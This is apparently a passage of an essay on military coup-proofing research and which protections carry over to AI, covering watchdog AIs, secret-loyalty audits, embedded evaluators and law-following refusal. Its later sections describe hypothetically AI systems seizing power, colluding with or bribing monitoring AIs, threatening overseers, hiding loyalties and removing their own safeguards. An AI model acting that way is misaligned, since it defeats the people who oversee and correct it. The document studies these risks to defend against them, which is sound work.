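This problem affects De Bruin's finding about new forces and coup attempts. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may set up a new guard, and the plotters may then act as they had always intended. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin thinks new forces provoke attempts, but says her evidence cannot rule out this other explanation.

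Her finding about success is probably more reliable. Counterbalancing should look less effective than it is if threatened rulers tend to face stronger plotters, or if only well-prepared plotters dare to attack a ruler with a second force. But rulers who are able to create a second force may be more secure for other reasons. De Bruin checked whether the strength of the military might explain her results and found it only weakly related to either counterbalancing or the success of coups.

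Other researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things. Powell lists several studies, including one by De Bruin, in which coup-proofing reduces the likelihood of coups. Gassebner and colleagues tested possible explanations for coup attempts, and measures to prevent coups did not pass their test. Gutmann, one of Gassebner's co-authors, wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He considers this consistent with her results, but would like to see how her findings on coup success change with older measures of counterbalancing. In an earlier description of her project, De Bruin argued that those measures were inconsistent about which forces they included and covered limited places and periods, which could bias the results.

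The appointment of loyalists is harder to measure than counterbalancing. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* records each ethnic group's share of Middle Eastern armies between 1946 and 2013, separately for officers and ordinary soldiers. This helps researchers test claims about rulers who fill an army with their own community, but ethnicity is only a rough guide to loyalty, since even Rifaat al-Asad, the Syrian president's brother, challenged him for power in 1984.

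Whether coup-proofing appears to work also depends on whether the risk is measured per year or over a ruler's whole time in office. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became less common but argues that a ruler's risk of eventually falling to one remained high. These can both be true if rulers stay in office longer. Suppose that half of all rulers eventually lose power in a coup. A country whose rulers each last 5 years will have about ten coups in a century, compared with about two if they each last 25 years. Coup-proofing would then have kept rulers in power much longer without reducing their chance of eventually being removed by a coup.

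Recent work examines when rulers should act. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) asks how dictators manage to divide their armed forces when doing so may provoke the military to retaliate, and studies how failed coups affect counterbalancing. A failed coup could be a good opportunity, because the plotters have exposed themselves and the army may be too weak or frightened to object. After the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan purged the military and the public service. Ülgül and Demir argue that a country like Turkey, with a long history of military involvement in politics, will struggle to keep ambitious officers out unless it uses several kinds of coup-proofing at once.

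### The price in fighting power

The skills and freedom that help an army win battles can also help it seize the capital. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) uses this to explain why some authoritarian armies fight well and others badly. It compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq on how they promoted officers, trained troops, organised command and shared information. Regimes that fear coups tend to handle all four in ways that waste their military strength.

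South Vietnam had strong reasons to build a capable army because it faced a dangerous enemy, and it had American money and advisers to help. But one of its generals said after the war that President Thieu, who ruled from the mid-1960s, did not want good men in senior posts because he feared they would overthrow him. According to American records that Talmadge cites, 66 per cent of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training in the first half of 1969, and only 4 per cent did a month or more.

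Political control didn't have to ruin an army when its purpose wasn't to prevent a coup. North Vietnam's ruling party also interfered constantly in its army, and placed political officers even in small units. But the country had no history of coups, and many of its leaders held senior posts in both the party and the army. The party promoted officers largely on ability, trained large and small units realistically, let commanders make decisions in battle, and encouraged soldiers to report what had gone wrong.

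The two states differed in other ways that might explain the contrast. The North had more popular nationalism and had gained experience fighting the French, while American protection reduced the South's need to improve. Talmadge's best answer is the South's 1st Division, which was stationed near the northern border, where it was under heavy attack and too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Thieu gave it a capable commander with little interest in politics, who chose his officers on merit and trained them regularly. Comparing the division with the rest of the South's army holds the country and its ally constant, although its exceptional commander may account for part of the difference.

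Talmadge and Quinlivan disagree about training. Quinlivan thinks technical skill can discourage coups, because a well-trained officer who sees a parallel army will want overwhelming force before he moves. He will need more units, planning and messages, any of which could expose him. Talmadge argues that rulers usually fear skill and suppress it. Iraq both suppressed and encouraged skill at different times. As defeat by Iran became a real possibility in 1987, Saddam expanded the Republican Guard and moved many competent officers into it.

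Coup-proofing can make an army less effective even when its individual units are good. Before the war with Israel in 1973, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal, but Syria gave them to its guards and to divisions held behind the front. The Syrian troops who made the first, surprise assault therefore had older equipment. In 1990, according to the Iraqi army's chief of staff, the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

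Talmadge thinks rulers accept these drawbacks because a coup can remove them in a day, while wars and rebellions usually leave time to respond. Rulers may change their approach when a foreign enemy becomes the greater danger. Stalin purged his officers before the Second World War, but after Germany invaded he moved back towards practices suited to fighting.

### Armies that stay out of politics

A government that has little reason to fear its officers can train and promote them freely. Democracies usually try to prevent coups through law and professional norms. In the political scientist Samuel Huntington's ideal, which Talmadge discusses, politicians leave purely military matters to officers, and officers keep out of politics.

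Strong institutions can also make a coup less rewarding. Under one-man rule, a rival may be able to take control by arresting or killing one person. If the law names a successor and officials would obey that person, capturing the president achieves less. But elections alone don't provide this protection. Talmadge counts three coups in Turkey between 1960 and 1980 and two in Thailand since 2006. She also argues that some one-party states are about as safe from coups as stable democracies. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project, found that the military's influence in government was by far the strongest predictor of coups. This is consistent with the case for keeping soldiers out of politics, although that influence may result from earlier coups.

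The norm of obedience can help a president who breaks the law. In July 2021 President Kais Saied of Tunisia ordered the army to shut down parliament, and it obeyed. Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* attributes this partly to favours, including promotions and a ministerial post for a military doctor. Officers who had learned to stay out of politics also thought that refusing would be political. One Tunisian general said that calling the order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". De Bruin's results do not cover this danger, because she studied traditional military coups and left out self-coups.

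## Which protections against coups carry over to AI?

Rulers who guard against coups rely on their officers having careers, rivals and something to lose. AI systems may have none of these, so some protections don't carry over and others need a new basis. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, has the fullest list of AI versions of these protections. It mainly addresses people who use AI to seize power, and a rule that stops a general from misusing an obedient AI system may do little against a system that seeks power for itself.

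### Purges, pay and rival guards

A ruler who distrusts a colonel can retire him, post him to a distant province or raise his salary. Developers can likewise withdraw a model they distrust, but this protects them less than replacing a colonel protects a ruler if the new model comes from much the same training and has the same aims. The prospect of removal can also prompt a model, like an officer, to attempt a takeover early. Rotating officers between posts is meant to stop them from building a personal following. This carries over even less well, because copies of one model may not need to build one.

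Pay gives officers more to lose, and a better lawful position could do the same for an AI system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how developers could justify deploying powerful AI systems, suggests rewards such as control of a large server after a few years of work. But suppose a successful seizure of power is worth 1 to a system and getting caught is worth 0. If the system wants to transform the world, it might value the server at only 0.01, and people would then have to catch it more than 99 per cent of the time to deter it. The server could also help it seize power.

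Developers could instead try to train systems whose wants are easy to satisfy. In one version, a system cares only about a number that its developers control. They set it to 0.9 for normal behaviour and 0 if they catch the system plotting. If a successful plot could bring at most 1, a more than 10 per cent chance of getting caught would deter the system. The difficulty is showing that the system cares about nothing else.

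According to De Bruin, counterbalancing the army with a second armed force works largely because that force fears a junta would disband it. If copies of one model ran both forces, they would not have this reason to oppose each other, and even two different models might not mind being disbanded. Developers would therefore have to train models to be willing to resist a coup, as soldiers are out of self-interest.

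### Divided command and several suppliers

A general who wants to move many troops has to go through subordinates, and some of them might refuse. Forethought suggests two ways to keep this obstacle when weapons are autonomous. A different officer could control each small group of weapons, or several people could have to approve a large group's orders before it acts, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Either would hinder a president planning a self-coup. They would hinder an AI system only if the weapons really could not act without the approvals and the system could not deceive the people who gave them. Both would slow decisions in wartime.

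Forethought also recommends that armies buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, and that these suppliers use AI from several developers. How much this helps depends on what the uncompromised systems do during a coup. In the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that secret control of 10 per cent of the systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

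The table below assumes that each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of delivering systems that are loyal to a plotter.

| Arrangement | Chance that a plotter controls enough to win |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% |
| Three suppliers, and loyal systems fight, so the plotter needs two | 0.7% |
| Three suppliers, and loyal systems stand aside, so the plotter needs one | 14% |
| As in the second row, but a shared design tool has a 2% chance of corrupting all three | At least 2% |

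If loyal systems stand aside, adding suppliers makes a coup easier, because the plotter has more chances to compromise one. Buying from several companies therefore protects against a coup only if their systems will oppose one another. The last row shows why Forethought considers more than which companies hold the contracts. Three manufacturers that all design their weapons with one developer's AI could share a hidden flaw.

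Davidson suggests that two companies' systems could have different powers over the same robot. For example, OpenAI's system might control it, while Anthropic's could shut it down. A plotter who had compromised the first system could then still be stopped with the second. But an enemy who compromised the second could disable the whole robot force, so the arrangement lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of defeat in war.

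A legislature also has more to inspect when there are more suppliers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six AI systems including licence-plate readers and vans with live facial recognition, finds that fragmented systems can escape oversight because they are decentralised.

### AI systems that check one another

Saddam Hussein had several security agencies watch the army and each other. Clymer and colleagues propose an AI version, which they call coup-proofing. Some AI systems do the work, and others act as "watchdogs" over them. Developers reward a watchdog that convincingly shows that a worker or another watchdog has attempted something forbidden, and punish it for an unjustified accusation. This raises the chance that a misbehaving system gets caught, so developers need to offer less reward for good behaviour.

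For the scheme to work, people must be able to tell whether an accusation is true, which gets harder as the work becomes more advanced. The watchdogs must also not collude with the systems they watch. Clymer and colleagues suggest training systems so that their goals are unlikely to coincide, and arranging the work so that many systems would have to cooperate to do serious harm. Goldstein similarly favours a wide range of AI architectures, so that the systems think differently and find it harder to act together. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people fail to overpower a man with six bullets because they can't coordinate.

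Suppose a watchdog system gets a reward worth 1 for exposing a plot. The plotter offers it a share of power worth 10 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, so the offer is worth 2 if the watchdog believes it. But once the plotter had won, it would no longer need the watchdog, and nothing would force it to keep its promise. If the watchdog thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that it would, the offer is worth 0.8 and reporting the plot is better. The same commitment problem that makes peace between states harder also makes this kind of bribery harder. It offers no protection if the two systems have the same goals, because the plotter then has no need to offer a bribe. Copies of one model may have the same goals, though whether they would share a plan is disputed.

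Clymer and colleagues think developers could make a moderately strong argument of this kind without major research advances. They doubt that it would hold for strongly superhuman systems, which might evade the incentives. Human overseers can also yield to threats. The paper describes a survey of thirty people in which 17 per cent said they would not report an AI system's misbehaviour if the system threatened to make them suffer later. The survey is tiny, and what people say about an imaginary threat may differ from what they would do.

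### Audits for secret loyalties

Governments vet officers before giving them sensitive commands. The AI counterpart is auditing a model for hidden aims. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish testing a model's behaviour from examining its weights. They note that over 60 per cent of US federal employees now use AI daily, which gives adversaries more reason to tamper with it. They also propose a centre, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies would share threat information.

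Forethought recommends giving auditors the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code with its change history. An audit done when the army buys a system may come too late, because an earlier model with a secret loyalty might already have helped to build it. Companies should also divide the training process between teams and have several people review the code, so that no executive acting alone can insert a secret loyalty. These precautions slow research, and wider access increases the risk of leaks.

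Audits can help against both kinds of coup, since a hidden aim is dangerous whether a chief executive put it there or it arose by accident in training. But the auditors need to be about as skilled as the developer. If one company were far ahead, outside auditors might not know what to look for, and the company's own AI auditors might share the loyalty they were meant to find. Two companies at a similar level could audit each other. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step towards this in August 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, each tested the other's public models for problems such as self-preservation and support for human misuse. Testing public models involves much less access than Forethought has in mind.

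### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 some outsiders gained more access to AI companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

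Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR researchers office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. The researchers do not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries its architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

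Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners answer to a public authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Financial ties are another concern, since Anthropic directly pays a second evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess.

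OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

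Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva).

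These arrangements are better suited to finding an AI system that defies its developers than to stopping a person who misuses one. A system with a secret loyalty ordered by the chief executive would still be obeying one of its developers. Evaluators who can't see customer data may also learn little about what an army does with a model. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement but not from a legal duty to accept audits, which is an argument for audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315.

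### Orders that AI systems should refuse

During South Korea's martial law crisis in December 2024, several commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented something worse, and warns that AI systems loyal to one person would remove such a check. To replace this check, the article proposes training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Developers would put these rules in their contracts with governments and in model specs, the documents that describe how a system should behave.

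The law might not prohibit secretly building a loyalty into an AI system, so Forethought's 2025 report has a separate rule against helping with it. The report also raises the more speculative idea that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

Someone also has to decide what the law means in a disputed case. If AI systems follow the intent of whoever wrote a rule, that person gains great power. If they defer completely to a committee or court, its members could use them to stage a coup. People would not obey a supreme court that suddenly claimed the powers of parliament and president, but an AI army trained to defer to the court might. If the systems interpret the text for themselves, a plotter may find a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution but recommends testing the systems on a very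 large number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

Refusing lawful orders by mistake also does harm. If a military system receives 10,000 lawful orders a year and mistakes 1 per cent of them for unlawful ones, it wrongly refuses 100 orders. Commanders would then press for weaker rules. Refusal may also not be enough to stop a coup, because a small disloyal force can win if the loyal systems only refuse to join it, as in the table of suppliers. An AI army that fought the coup would be a better protection, but it would have to decide for itself which side was the legitimate government.

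Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised the opposite worry, that AI systems could make the law too hard to break. American independence was illegal, and he thinks it should sometimes be possible for part of a state to break away. Davidson agreed that even carefully designed law-following AI might lock in too much. If California declared independence illegally but with wide support, the design of an automated army would already determine whether it tried to stop the secession.

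All these rules are most useful against people who try to misuse an AI system that follows its training. A system with unintended goals might learn the rules and still break them once it predicted that it would succeed.

### Who gets the strongest systems

Courts, legislatures and opposition parties can resist a president partly because they have lawyers, officials and information of their own. This would be much harder if only the president had AI better than any human strategist. Forethought therefore recommends sharing strategic capabilities publicly where possible, and otherwise with groups such as company employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties. Access has to include enough computing power, because the same model may perform much better with more of it.

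Some capabilities are too dangerous to share so widely. Forethought would give new hacking tools first to those who secure critical systems, and would limit weapons research to a few government bodies that could oversee one another. It considers giving access to only one actor the worst arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more neutral. It treats neither concentrated nor wide access as automatically safe, because the result depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

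Which protections carry over became a practical question with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking capabilities. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the danger of the model's capabilities from the question of who decides which institutions may use it. Forethought's article on government use reports that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Early access may help officials secure their systems, but it also gives the executive a temporary lead over the legislature and courts that are supposed to check it.

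### Learning that others are resisting

Plotters rely on officers not knowing what the others will do, so a fast, reliable way to find out would make a coup harder. In the earlier example of 94 commanders outside a plot, if 60 could prove to the other 34 within minutes that they were resisting, the 34 would have good reason to resist too.

Forethought's article proposes tools that verify who wrote a message and where it came from, and secure communication that a government can't easily monitor. The military also needs independent channels. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells them all the coup already has broad support. Officers who used several unrelated advisers, or could reach each other without going through one, would be harder to deceive.

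Secure channels can also hide a plot, and Forethought concedes that they would not stop a sudden takeover with advanced weapons. They matter most while people still run enough of the state for their refusal to make a difference. They could be especially useful for exposing an AI system that ruled through a human front.

### Rights and political participation

Other proposals are meant to make AI systems less inclined to seize power. In democracies, the losers of an election have less reason to rebel if they keep their property and might win next time. Barnett would extend legal rights to AI systems for a similar reason. Goldstein suggests property and contract rights, so that humans and AI systems both gain from trade. He also considers political participation, in which AI systems could become citizens of existing countries, ideally with a strong attachment to them, or have their own democratic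 state, perhaps in Antarctica.

Goldstein supports this proposal with the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. That evidence comes from human societies, where voters pay for wars and die in them, and it is less relevant to a coup inside one country. The proposal also depends on AI systems wanting things that rights can provide.

The main objection is that giving AIs rights also gives them some of the power that people are trying to protect. Suppose that a country has 50 million human voters and a company runs 100 million copies of its model there. If each copy could vote, the copies would have two-thirds of the votes, and the company could create more voters by buying more chips. If each model had one vote, all the copies together would count as one citizen, which might do little to satisfy them. One participant in Barnett's discussion thought that including AI systems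 in political decisions would require major changes to government, such as abandoning one person, one vote.

The right to sue over a broken contract would give AI systems much less power than a vote or territory would, and people could withdraw it more easily. An AI system might therefore not value it enough to give up a takeover attempt. An AI state would be a more credible concession, but human governments could then no longer switch off its data centres.

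### When protections conflict

Davidson thinks most measures against human coups also reduce the risk from AI systems with unintended goals. The main exception he sees is whether to combine AI development in one project. The two goals also conflict in several smaller ways.

| Measure | People using AI to seize power | An AI system seizing power for itself |
|---|---|---|
| One central project | Makes it easier for a few people to control the best systems | May reduce racing and improve safety work and security |
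| AI systems that refuse unlawful orders | Denies plotters obedient soldiers | May make it harder for people to correct a system with bad aims |
| Remote off-switches for weapons | A plotter who holds the switch could disarm loyal forces | Lets people stop the weapons |
| Wide access to strong systems | Gives opponents similar help | Puts dangerous systems in more places |
| Votes for AI systems | A leader who controls the systems gains their votes | May give the systems less reason to rebel |

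A central project would have no rival to audit it, and if a government relied on it for everything, all the government's systems could share the same hidden loyalty. But competing companies may cut corners on safety. Davidson's rough guess is a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States and a similar chance of AI takeover, though he calls the figure "very made up". Nobody has measured how much a central project would change either risk. If it halved the chance of takeover, then on Davidson's numbers it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a human coup by less than five percentage points. This assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad and rarely happen together.

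Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project, with real checks on the people in charge, could be safer than the present situation, in which few rules restrain company leaders or the executive branch. He would still prefer several companies under strong regulation. For a central project, Forethought recommends oversight by courts and legislative committees, limits on any one official's authority, and letting several organisations sell access to the systems the project trains.

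### Who could remove the safeguards?

A president or chief executive who wanted to seize power could first try to dismantle the measures meant to stop him. Forethought accepts this but gives several reasons to introduce such measures anyway. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their access or their vote on important decisions. Many potential plotters may be opportunists who would act if a coup were easy but not spend years preparing one. Since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have reason to support limits now.

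The argument about opportunists is the most persuasive of these, because it doesn't require the safeguards to survive a determined attack. Terms of service are weaker than they look, since a government may be able to change suppliers. Forethought's article also notes that contracts often forbid a company from retaining data on how the government uses its systems, so the company might never learn of a violation. In the United States, the only policy specifically governing autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time.

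Forethought's article therefore favours legal limits, perhaps passed through the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. It also suggests that AI researchers pledge not to work on certain uses of AI, while companies still depend on them enough to listen. Both measures could leave a democracy weaker against a foreign rival if they delay military AI, a risk the article treats as serious.

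An AI system might remove safeguards too, and it would not need a president's authority if it already did much of the maintenance. This would be much easier at a company that let one model write its security code, review its audits and train its successor. Keeping people or unrelated systems in charge of some of those tasks would make it harder, but the company would save less from automation. Forethought wants such protections in place before AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup, because after that point the people and systems best placed to weaken the protections would also have the most to gain from doing so.
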